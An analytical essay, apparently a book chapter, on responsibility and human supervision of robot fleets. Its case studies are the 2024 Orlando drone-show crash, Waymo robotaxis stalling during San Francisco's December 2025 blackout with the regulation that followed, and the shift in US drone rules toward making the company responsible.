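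Suppose a hired supervisor orders a survey of a building, the dispatching software selects six drones, and one of them hits a person in the street. She can fairly answer for ordering a survey there at that time, given what the display showed her. Whoever wrote and tested the dispatching and navigation software should explain why that drone went and why it took that route. The company decided to put a hundred robots in her care. If it chose that number because her workload looked tolerable, it still has to explain how it knew she would notice when something went wrong.

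## The Orlando drone show of 2024: one pilot, 500 drones and an injured child

On 21 December 2024, one pilot was supervising 500 drones at a free holiday show over Lake Eola, in downtown Orlando, when dozens of them collided and fell. One hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. Sky Elements, a Texas firm that puts on drone shows across the United States, operated the show. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its final report on 15 September 2026. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local radio station's story on the report, gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to position the show's centre correctly over the spot where the drones stood.

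Each drone in a light show follows a path that software worked out beforehand instead of reacting to its neighbours, so these drones were not a swarm in the sense used here, although the investigators call them one. The pilot uses nearly all of his judgement during the setup. Since the drones need no attention while they perform, the fan-out formula puts almost no limit on how many of them one pilot can supervise.

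### The last five minutes on the ground

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, from January 2025, describes the setup largely as the pilot remembered it. The crew laid out the drones in a grid on a small peninsula, ran the preflight checks and made sure all the show computers had the same programming. Then about five drones would not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi access points and had all 500 drones on the network about five minutes before showtime. They rebooted the whole fleet to bring it to "show ready" mode. All but two drones then showed green, and the crew removed those two, armed the rest and began the countdown.

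Nobody had sent the launch parameter file, which contained the final flight paths. The pilot could not see this from the green indicators, which apparently showed that a drone's systems were ready but not which path it held. He could have looked for confirmation that the file had arrived, and he had reason to, because some drones had just rejected launch data and a reboot can clear that kind of symptom without loading the data. But with 300 seconds for 500 drones, he had 0.6 seconds for each, so only software could have checked them all in time.

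The show's position was also wrong, and that was easier to check. WDBO reports that the centre was about 5 metres out of place and the heading about 7 degrees off, which moved the flight position about 18 metres closer to the spectators. Much of the shift probably came from the heading, since a turn of 7 degrees moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. Both settings apply to the whole show, so the pilot had only two entries to compare with the site plan and the drones on the ground. That should take a few minutes at most, regardless of the number of drones.

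The third error concerned the geofence, a virtual boundary at which the software acts to stop a stray drone. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had cut its standard buffer from 5 metres to 1, which moved the boundary closer to the planned flight area and further from the crowd, but the pilot's laptop still had the old setting. To catch this, he would have had to remember the change and open the setting, because the drones look equally healthy with either buffer. The extra 4 metres mattered less than the 18, but both reduced the same empty space in front of the audience.

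The pilot had worked about 300 shows in three years, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). He told investigators that delaying the start by five or ten minutes and going through his checklist once more might have made the difference. Nothing technical prevented a delay, but a holiday audience was waiting and a second show was due later that evening.

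### Less than a minute in the air

The first visible sign of trouble came at lift-off, when the layers of drones rose unevenly. As the drones lit up and moved towards their first picture, they shifted position and height, and some collided. The drone that hit the boy was in the air for less than a minute. FOX 35 Orlando reports that it climbed to about 138 feet, hovered briefly and came down after registering an impact. It reached 66 miles per hour before it crossed the geofence and was travelling at about 45 miles per hour when it hit him.

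A geofence can cut a drone's motors, but it can't stop a drone that is already moving fast. The empty ground beyond the fence protects the crowd, which is why the misalignment was so dangerous. At 66 miles per hour, a drone covers 18 metres in about 0.6 seconds, so once this one was heading for the crowd, no supervisor could have intervened in time.

The uneven lift-off was therefore the pilot's last useful warning, and he had well under a minute to work out what it meant. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates drones, later acted against him partly over his response. According to a summary by the trade publication DroneXL (2026), he noticed the failure but neither ordered the drones to hover nor stopped to assess the situation. The pilot said that pausing the show took several steps and that recovering the drones in mid-air, given their flight paths, would have been riskier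 than letting them finish.

The pilot's explanation is more convincing for the period after the collisions than for the period before them. Once drones had begun to fall, halting several hundred others might well have caused more crashes. The rest did land safely, though that doesn't prove he chose correctly. A hover command straight after lift-off had a better chance of helping the boy, but the pilot would have had to recognise within seconds that an untidy launch meant the flight paths were wrong.

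FOX 35 Orlando reported that the pilot lost control of 43 drones. The preliminary report lists 43 recovered drones and five more that probably sank in the lake, so the true number may be 48, almost a tenth of the fleet. The NTSB did not travel to the scene, and Sky Elements itself reviewed the aircraft logs and reported the 7-degree rotation. But the recovered drones' memory cards went to the NTSB's laboratory, so the final findings don't rest only on what the company and its pilot told investigators.

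### How one mistake reached every drone

In a show of this kind, each path is essentially a list of positions measured from a common centre and along a common heading. If someone moves the centre 5 metres, every path moves 5 metres. The drones stay the right distance from one another, so the formation can look perfect even when it is too close to the crowd. A supervisor can notice the error only by comparing the formation with something outside it, such as the shoreline.

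The drones collided because their instructions did not fit together. Other errors brought the wreckage closer to the audience, but an error that moved every drone equally would not have made them collide. WDBO reports that the misplaced centre led the system to assign drones to incorrect flight paths, presumably because it matched each drone in the grid to a starting point in a plan that no longer lined up with the grid. DroneXL reports that some drones were also running paths from the previous show. When someone adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones, though this mismatch did no harm if the other two were the ones the crew removed.

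Adding robots doesn't protect against mistakes like these. In a light show, an error in the shared setup is more dangerous than the failure of single drones. Suppose each drone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing independently during a show. A fleet of 500 would lose about one drone every two shows and would practically never lose 43 at once. If instead one setup in a thousand is wrong, most shows lose nothing, but about one show in a thousand has an error that affects all 500 drones.

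It also changes how much time a supervisor needs to understand a fleet. A supervisor of delivery drones needs more time for each extra drone she has to understand, but someone who confirms a show's centre, heading and flight file does it once for the whole fleet. In Orlando, a second person with ten minutes to spare could have made this check for all 500 drones, so the company did not have to choose between understanding the fleet and covering all of it.

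### Who paid

The boy suffered the most. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida mom of boy hurt in Lake Eola drone show mishap* reports that he needed open-heart surgery and that his family spent Christmas in intensive care. Strangers gave more than $35,000 through an online appeal. In August 2025 his mother sued the city and four companies for negligence and product liability. According to DroneDJ (2025), the complaint alleges permanent injuries, lasting emotional harm and a need for long-term medical care.

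Besides Sky Elements, she sued the makers of the drones and the Latvian firm behind the flight software. There is a fair argument for including the software firm. If its program could locate both the drones and the show's centre, it could have blocked the launch when the two were 5 metres apart, and that may have been the cheapest precaution anyone could have taken. No court has ruled on this. By September 2026 the parties had reached a confidential settlement, which still needed a judge's approval. If the judge approves it, the case will probably end without a public finding of fault.

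The amount the insurers will pay is also confidential. Florida law at the time generally capped a city's liability at $200,000 per claimant, so the companies and their insurers will probably pay most of any large sum. The city's other losses were modest. It cancelled the second show and had to answer the complaint's allegation that it had hired a vendor with earlier incidents.

Sky Elements lost business after the accident. FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control* reports that the FAA suspended the company's waiver to fly shows near crowds and at night. The city of Ocala voted to end its drone contract, according to ClickOrlando's *Holiday Drone Crash*, and DroneXL (2025) reports cancellations across the country. Some of these presumably hurt companies and towns that had nothing to do with the accident. The suspension did not last, and Sky Elements' *Drone Light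 Show Alliance Launches First Industry Standards for Safe, Compliant Operations* (2026) describes numerous successful shows during 2025.

The FAA suspended the pilot's licence in 2025 for "multiple safety violations" (FAA, 2026). DroneXL puts the usual length of such suspensions at 150 to 300 days. The pilot also told investigators that he felt horrible about what happened.

### Was the pilot a moral crumple zone?

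Elish drew her idea of the moral crumple zone mainly from two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed, when it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. They believed the reactor had plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. In Elish's account, much of the early blame went to the operators, although the control room had misled them.

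Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who seldom flew by hand at cruising height, put the aircraft into a stall, and it hit the water a little over four minutes later. News coverage concentrated on the pilots' errors, which were serious. Elish argues that automation had taken away much of their practice and then returned control to them at the hardest moment. She concludes that many people and machines now share control, but people still habitually assign responsibility to the nearest human.

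Two well-chosen accidents can show that this happens, but not how often. The operators and the pilots both made mistakes that mattered, but Elish's argument doesn't require them to be innocent, only that they took more of the blame than their share of the control.

The green indicators at Lake Eola closely resemble the light at Three Mile Island. Both reassured the person in charge but showed something slightly different from what he needed to know. Other facts support Elish's reading. WDBO reports that Sky Elements had no formal process for independently verifying the critical settings before launch. The company changed its geofence standard and evidently had no system to ensure that the change reached every laptop. Yet the probable cause, as WDBO gives it, is one omission by one man. Two statements by Sky Elements point to the pilot without naming him. In January 2025 the company attributed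 the accident to actions "outside the scope" of its procedures, and after the final report it acknowledged that those procedures "were not followed that night".

On the other hand, the pilot had far more control than Elish's term suggests. He was responsible for positioning the show, could have delayed the start, and saw the uneven lift-off. The company also faced consequences, since it lost its waiver for a time and faces the claim for damages. An NTSB finding is not a verdict, and federal law keeps the agency's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, but a reader who sees "probable cause" next to "pilot" will probably take it as one.

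The term fits him only in part. Suspending his licence was reasonable, because he skipped steps he could have taken. But he did not decide that one person's memory should be the only safeguard for 500 drones, and anyone who looks only at his error will miss that decision. The money went mostly to the right place, but the explanation blamed him too much.

### The safety driver in Tempe

The split between money and blame was sharper after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. When it finally recognised the danger, it held back braking for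 a second, a delay designed to avoid false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer drove. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

Vasquez had been looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and failure to guard against the complacency that automation causes as contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. It settled with Herzberg's relatives within two weeks of the crash, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

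Vasquez is a better example of a moral crumple zone than the Orlando pilot, though not a perfect one. If she had been watching, she might well have braked in time, and she knew that watching was her job. But the job required her to do nothing for hours and then react within seconds, which people do badly. The company that designed the job and removed her colleague faced no charge. The Orlando pilot actively entered settings and decided when to start, so his mistakes were more fully his own, yet his penalty was far lighter than a criminal conviction. The difference in penalties probably reflects the death in Tempe and the phone in Vasquez's hand more than any principle about supervisors.

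### More time, a second pilot and more training

Soon after the accident, Sky Elements proposed more time on site, a check by the chief pilot or a second-in-command before each launch, and further training for pilots. It later also required two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, larger safety zones and locked flight settings.

More time would have helped only if the pilot had used it to work out what had gone wrong. He had about five minutes after the network recovered, and the crew spent at least some of that time turning the remaining indicators green. Ten more minutes of the same work would still have left the flight file unsent. Extra time helps a crew understand a fault if they must find out why drones rejected data before rebooting them, and if the pilot can delay a show without having to justify the delay to an impatient client.

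A second verifier is the most promising remedy, provided that person checks independently. If two people each miss one wrong setting in twenty and work independently, both will miss it about once in 400 times. If the second person looks at the first one's screen and agrees, the rate stays close to one in twenty. To catch the Orlando error, the verifier would have had to compare the show's centre with the drones' measured positions, because two people can look at the same green indicators and both be wrong.

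Regulators have already loosened this requirement. Sky Elements announced in January 2026 that an updated FAA waiver allowed the second certified pilot to make the checks remotely when the control system meets "Tier 1" standards. Those standards come from an industry body that Sky Elements backs and was funding for its first year. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026), which covers the company's flights at a site in Texas in September and October 2026, goes further and lets a "Virtual Co-Pilot" process from the company's handbook replace the second pilot on such systems. Remote checking could work well if the display shows the drones' true positions, but it is less likely to catch something that a person at the water's edge would notice by looking at the crowd. The same document allows one pilot to fly up to 18,825 drones, nearly 38 times as many as in Orlando, with one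 visual observer for every 500 drones.

Locked settings would have prevented the geofence error without requiring the pilot to understand anything. They can't prevent errors in the centre or the heading, which someone has to enter afresh at each site. The 2026 waiver has a more useful rule for those errors, which requires a new checklist after any change to the final show settings that could affect the flight. The waiver also makes a named company officer responsible to the FAA for safety, though the American drone-delivery rules shift more responsibility to the company.

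General training seems the weakest remedy, since the pilot had already done 300 shows. Practising failed launches in a simulator would be more useful, because an uneven lift-off is rare and leaves no time to think. The 2026 waiver reduces the need for judgement at that moment. If five or more drones behave abnormally, the pilot must hold the show and land them. He must land immediately if three reach the outer geofence, or if a collision does not trigger the drones' normal emergency response. The Orlando show could not have continued under those rules. But the rules depend on software that can land hundreds of drones without causing new collisions, and the pilot said he didn't stop the show because of the risk of such collisions.

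## San Francisco's robotaxis in the blackout of December 2025

A year after one bad setup affected 500 drones in Orlando, a problem outside the fleet disrupted San Francisco's robotaxis. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the power company PG&E cut electricity to about a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had hundreds of driverless taxis on the road that day. Over the afternoon and evening, they made nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, in some cases in front of buses, fire crews and an ambulance.

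### How a car gets advice

A Waymo car drives itself, but its software can send a question to a human remote assistance agent when it encounters something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane. The agent reviews the situation and replies, perhaps by suggesting a path around the obstacle. The software can use or reject the advice, and it often resolves the problem before the agent replies.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who do this work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its agents advise a truck much as a dispatcher advises a human driver. Waymo rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because those dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, its agents do not watch the cars. Each agent answers a single question, usually within seconds, then returns to a pool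 to wait for the next question from any car. They are supervisors only in a limited sense, because an agent may understand one junction without learning that forty other cars have just asked about junctions nearby.

Waymo also does not let the agents drive the cars remotely, except with a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour. When Waymo wrote to Markey, nobody had used that tool outside training. An agent who knew that an ambulance was stuck behind a car could suggest a path, but could not drive the car out of the way.

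Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for its 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A team based only in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their agents step in, so outsiders can't tell how busy Waymo's 70 are on a normal day.

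### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Most of what the public knows about that day comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. Waymo (2026) filed its account on 30 January. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also written on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, followed two weeks later. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) adds the text messages between the mayor and Waymo's chief executive.

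| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3 pm | City dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline for first responders | SFMTA |
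| About 5 pm | Questions from the cars rise far above the usual number | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, gets stuck behind a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:32 pm | The city tells robotaxi companies to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car then blocks a fire crew | SFMTA |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the Grant Avenue car | Mass Transit |
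| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and starts clearing its cars off the streets | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about stopped cars | SFMTA |
| 8:24 pm | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear | Mass Transit |

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also asks a human agent to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had few cars on the road. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and for several hours the arrangement mostly worked. Then requests arrived faster than the agents could answer them, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply.

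Waymo counts 829 cars that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and left the car unable to continue without outside help, under the state's definition. After more than 96% of these stops, the car later drove on by itself. In the remaining 63 cases, someone had to retrieve it.

The same surge slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders, which made it harder for the city to report a blocked ambulance. Dispatchers called 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had failed before, although Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge. During another emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

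### How many cars stalled, and why they waited

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) later wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled, but it almost certainly mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Its figure can't be right if only 829 cars were in the area. The Voice of San Francisco reports a Waymo spokesperson's figure of just over 800 cars, which implies an average of just under two stops per car.

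Even the correct figure is only a rough measure of the disruption. It includes cars held up by ordinary traffic and omits stops shorter than two minutes, although a 90-second stop in the middle of a busy junction can do real harm. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* describes the 63 retrieved cars as stopped in intersections, but Waymo's total includes cars that had parked out of the way.

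Accounts also differ on why the cars waited. CBS News reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo says the cars' questions got through but waited in a queue, so the answers came too slowly. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered both explanations soon after the blackout and suggested a third, that agents may have replied promptly with advice that the cars' software rejected.

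The queue probably caused most of the long waits and lost connections caused some. Waymo could not have received a surge of requests unless many cars still had a connection. It also told Markey in its letter that a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over, so cars that lost contact should have parked rather than waited in junctions. The cars may not have behaved as designed, though. The timing doesn't settle the question, because the surge came hours after the fire and backup batteries at mobile masts can also run down after a few hours. Waymo could resolve it by publishing when each request arrived and when each answer went out.

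### Eight hundred questions and seventy agents

To illustrate how such a queue forms, suppose 800 cars each send one question at the same moment, all 70 agents are free, and every answer takes 30 seconds. The agents can answer 140 cars a minute, so 520 are still waiting after two minutes. The last cars reach an agent after five and a half minutes and have an answer after six.

On an ordinary day, if 3,000 cars each sent one question an hour at random moments, answering them would occupy about 25 of the 70 agents, and a car would hardly ever have to wait. The control ratio is the same as in the blackout, but the cars need help at different times. A company that sets its ratio by the average workload, or by a fan-out formula that assumes robots need help in turn, has not tested whether that ratio is adequate when many robots need help at once.

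More agents would shorten the wait, but with 140 of them the last car in the example would still wait three minutes for an answer. Answering every car within 30 seconds would take 800 agents, nearly all of whom would have nothing to do for most of the year.

The cars did not all request help at once, which made the real evening easier to handle than the example. But the agents were also serving other cities, and Waymo lets them answer only the kinds of question they are certified to answer. If 20 agents were available for questions about dark signals and each answer took a minute, the last of 800 cars would wait 40 minutes. A car that crossed one dark junction would also soon reach another and might request help again.

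The order in which agents answer requests also matters. Smith suspects that companies in this industry have poor systems for prioritizing requests when agents have more than they can handle, and he noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If agents answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car at the back of a jam before the one at the front, and the cleared car still can't move.

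An individual agent could hardly have seen this pattern, because it was visible only to someone looking at all the questions together. Waymo had a team for managing incidents, but it did not add an automatic alert for a sudden rise in questions about dead signals until after the blackout. Anyone standing in the affected streets could see that the lights were out. As with the setup check in Orlando, one person who knew this and could send the information to every car could have done more than hundreds of extra agents.

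### Who bore the cost

The city's filing records the ambulance's delay but not what happened to the waiting patient, who probably had the most at stake. Firefighters at the fire that caused the blackout had to spend time on a robotaxi. Stopped Waymo cars blocked Muni buses or trams in seven reported incidents, and held one up for 41 minutes. None of these people is likely to be compensated, because they would have to show that a particular car delayed them, rather than the gridlock caused by the blackout. SFMTA concedes that even the city finds it hard to separate the two causes.

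If a dispatcher costs $100 an hour, the 31 calls cost the city only about $260 in staff time. But dispatchers made those calls within five hours, on a day when 911 calls were about 40% above average, and the calls took up about half of one dispatcher's time over that period. A fee based on staff time would recover the wages but give Waymo little reason to change anything. To reflect the delay to emergency services, the fee would have to be far larger.

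Waymo lost fares from Saturday evening until it resumed service the next day, and it paid its own staff to retrieve cars. Its reputation also suffered because videos of stranded cars spread widely. In contrast to the 2018 crash in Tempe, people blamed the company directly, and no single worker became publicly associated with the failure.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Bilal Mahmood, a member of San Francisco's legislature, asked how Waymo could justify relying on agents in the Philippines in an emergency. Markey's office also objects that these agents need only a Philippine driving licence and that signals take longer to reach them. The licence may affect the quality of their advice. The distance had almost nothing to do with the delays in the blackout, and moving every agent to Arizona would not have shortened the queue, because the distance adds about a tenth of a second to a signal's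 journey in each direction and the cars were waiting for minutes.

At the hearing, Waymo's representative, Sam Cooper, apologised and accepted "full responsibility for the communication gaps", which covers the hotline but does not clearly cover the stalled cars. The company also only partly fulfilled its duty to explain itself. It first withheld the number of stops as confidential, then released it three weeks later. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined at the hearing to disclose how long cars had obstructed traffic, how many agents it had for each car in operation, or when it would have more capacity. A city would need those figures to judge whether the same thing could happen again.

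### More human help, or less?

Smith argues that the public in effect subsidises robotaxi companies, because police and fire crews in places like San Francisco and Austin do work that helps the companies develop and run their cars. This subsidy continues even when there is no disaster. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* that calls from San Francisco's traffic management centre to Waymo about driverless-car incidents have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024. Waymo has also trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, presumably mostly during working hours that the public pays for.

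Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, says the benefits of robotaxis may outweigh these burdens, but he wants people to acknowledge the burdens. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), he argues that regulators should respond to a failure in a blackout by demanding proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, who helped add waiting time to the fan-out formula, says in the same article that the federal government should regulate remote operations and ensure there is backup for catastrophic failures.

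Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, took almost the opposite view. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, that regulators caused the trouble by requiring one, and that less human involvement would make the cars safer. His claim about regulators is weak, because a rule that a car must have a connection does not oblige it to wait in a junction for an answer, and Waymo itself describes the confirmations as a precaution it chose.

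Markey's claim about human involvement is better supported. His report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after an agent had given the car incorrect information. An agent's check can therefore introduce a mistake as well as catch one. Waymo presents the car's ability to reject bad advice as a safeguard, but it did not prevent the error in this case.

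Riggs and Cummings disagree less than it seems. If cars need less help with routine questions, more agents are free for the problems software can't solve, which are the ones Cummings wants a backup for. Neither proposal requires a car to stop in a traffic lane while it waits. Smith makes this point using the standard levels of driving automation. A level 4 system must be able to reach a safe condition without human help, while a level 3 system may depend on a person to take over. Smith suggests that if a car pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at level 3.

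Waymo claims in its letter to Markey that, over their first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers had in the same areas. The company produced this comparison itself, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in its own analysis of federal data that the crash rate per million miles is falling. If the 90% figure is even roughly right, the cars may prevent far more harm in a year than they caused in the blackout.

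That strongly supports allowing the cars on the road, but it is little reason not to prepare for emergencies. Crash statistics don't include delayed ambulances, and Waymo can plan better for a power cut without losing the safety benefit. As the fleet grows, the total harm from crashes can also rise even while the crash rate falls. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road.

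### Fewer confirmations

Waymo's main remedy addresses the cause of this particular failure by having the cars send fewer requests for help. The company can now notify cars that an area is blacked out, which explains the dead signals there. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that Chinmay Jain, a product director, told the hearing that cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights in a regional outage. In the illustrative queue, if nine in ten cars stop sending requests, only 80 requests arrive and the last is answered after a minute. Doubling the staff would cut that wait only to three minutes.

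The remedy removes a human check, and nobody outside Waymo can say how many mistakes that check prevented. Suppose the cars sent 2,000 confirmation requests that day and agents prevented a mistaken crossing once in every 500. Without the requests, four cars would have entered a junction at the wrong moment. If agents almost always said yes, removing the check would make almost no difference. Waymo logs every exchange, so it must know how often agents prevented a mistake, and publishing that figure would make the remedy much easier to trust.

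Whoever marks the blacked-out area also makes one decision for all the cars inside it. This is a better use of human judgement than hundreds of separate confirmations, but that person needs good information and still has to decide when to act. The Voice of San Francisco reports that, on the night of the blackout, Waymo decided to suspend its service around the time PG&E's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic. Cooper told the hearing that the company had not paused immediately because it wanted passengers to finish their trips.

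The remedy of fewer confirmations is also specific to dark signals. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after San Francisco's fireworks, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Fewer confirmations would not have helped a car with a flat battery. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, then asked the state what could be done.

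### What the states now require

Lurie had to ask because San Francisco cannot regulate robotaxis. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the driving permits, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. The city therefore has no say in how many robotaxis are on the streets its workers have to clear. In its February filing, SFMTA asked the state to require robotaxi companies to have emergency plans and test them in exercises, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. It also asked for data on where cars stop and for how long. Waymo had argued in its filing that the blackout raised no safety issue that the commission's rule-making needed to address.

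AB 1777, a California law that took effect in July 2026, deals with part of the problem. It sets standards for communication between robotaxi companies and first responders, and lets emergency officials use a geofence message to tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. At the March hearing, Mahmood contrasted the 30 seconds he said the law required with the 50 minutes a dispatcher had spent on the phone.

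A faster hotline would have helped in December. The geofence would probably have helped less, because the city was already sending similar messages. It sent two about the Grant Avenue fire within five minutes, and a Waymo car still blocked the road. A message can divert a moving car, but once a car has stopped and is waiting for an answer, the company needs an agent who can get it moving or a crew close enough to fetch it.

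The DMV adopted further rules on 28 April 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), they let police cite the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and let the department restrict part of a fleet's operations without withdrawing the whole permit. The first rule puts the penalty on the operating company when there is no driver to cite. The department had also said after the blackout that it was drafting standards for remote drivers. Waymo insists that it has no remote drivers, only agents who advise, so standards that covered only remote drivers would leave out the agents whose backlog stopped the cars.

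Texas, where Waymo also operates, long allowed driverless cars with few conditions and barred its cities from adding their own. A 2025 state law now requires companies to obtain authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially, and to give first responders a plan for dealing with them. The state can suspend or restrict the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. Neither state goes as far as Britain's plan to license the operators of driverless fleets, and neither sets a number of cars per agent. The queue example suggests that a fixed ratio would be a poor rule. It would be more useful to require companies to show how long the last car would wait if a third of a city's fleet requested help at once.

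### The freeway order of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV used its power to restrict part of a fleet, barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 on 5 November, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 on 6 November. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets.

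Waymo's cars had failed in a similar way before. The company had paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June because its software had failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Service returned in the summer after a software update. Because the three cars on Route 101 shared their software, they could all make the same mistake about whether the road was open.

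On the freeway, these cars drove on where they should have stopped or asked, whereas cars in the December blackout stopped to ask about junctions that most of them could have crossed safely. The recall filing, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, attributed the incursions partly to a failure to recognise the construction zone and partly to giving too much priority to other hazards. If the software doesn't recognise a closed road, it has no reason to ask, so an agent can't help even if one is free. Asking less often is therefore an improvement only where the software is right to be confident, and a low number of requests doesn't show that it is.

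The order also puts the burden of proof on Waymo, which loses freeway service until it shows the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Any delay hurts the company, so it has a direct reason to fix the fault. After the blackout, by contrast, Waymo resumed service the next day, and the city had to spend months asking for the data. The restriction also affects passengers, who must take slower routes or ride with human drivers. If Waymo's safety claims hold on freeways, some of them may be less safe. The DMV had good grounds to accept that risk for a time, because there were construction workers in the closed lanes and a fix had already failed once.

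A week after the order, heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco Bay. Waymo had reduced its fleet in advance because of the forecast, and it paused the service at about 11 am. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists one car that blocked a flooded junction and another that broke down, far fewer than the 42 incidents the city recorded in the blackout, though the counts come from different sources and are only loosely comparable. Taking cars off the road early is the most dependable of Waymo's precautions because those cars then need no help from agents or firefighters. It works for a storm that can be forecast, but Koopman's earthquake would come without warning, while the whole fleet was out.

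## American drone-delivery rules: moving responsibility from the pilot to the company

California could take Waymo's cars off the freeways without finding a driver at fault, because the company holds the permit. For small commercial drones, by contrast, the FAA's Part 107 rules, finalised in 2016, require every flight to have a remote pilot in command, who has passed an FAA test and has final authority over the flight. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108 for drones that fly too far away for the crew to see. These rules would move much of the pilot's responsibility to the operating company.

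### One pilot, one drone

Part 107 covers drones of up to 55 pounds. The crew must keep the drone in sight, and a pilot may fly only one at a time. The FAA amended the rule in 2021 to allow some flights over people and at night, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, but it kept the line-of-sight and one-drone limits. A company that wants one pilot to oversee several drones must apply for a waiver and show the FAA that the operation will be safe. Sky Elements needed a waiver to put a single pilot in charge of 500 drones over Lake Eola.

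The FAA issued each waiver in one person's name, even when a whole company relied on it. DRONELIFE (2025) points out that this person also took on the responsibility and liability. At a firm with dozens of pilots, one employee could therefore have to answer to the FAA for flights she had never seen, and she might have no say over hiring, software or the schedule.

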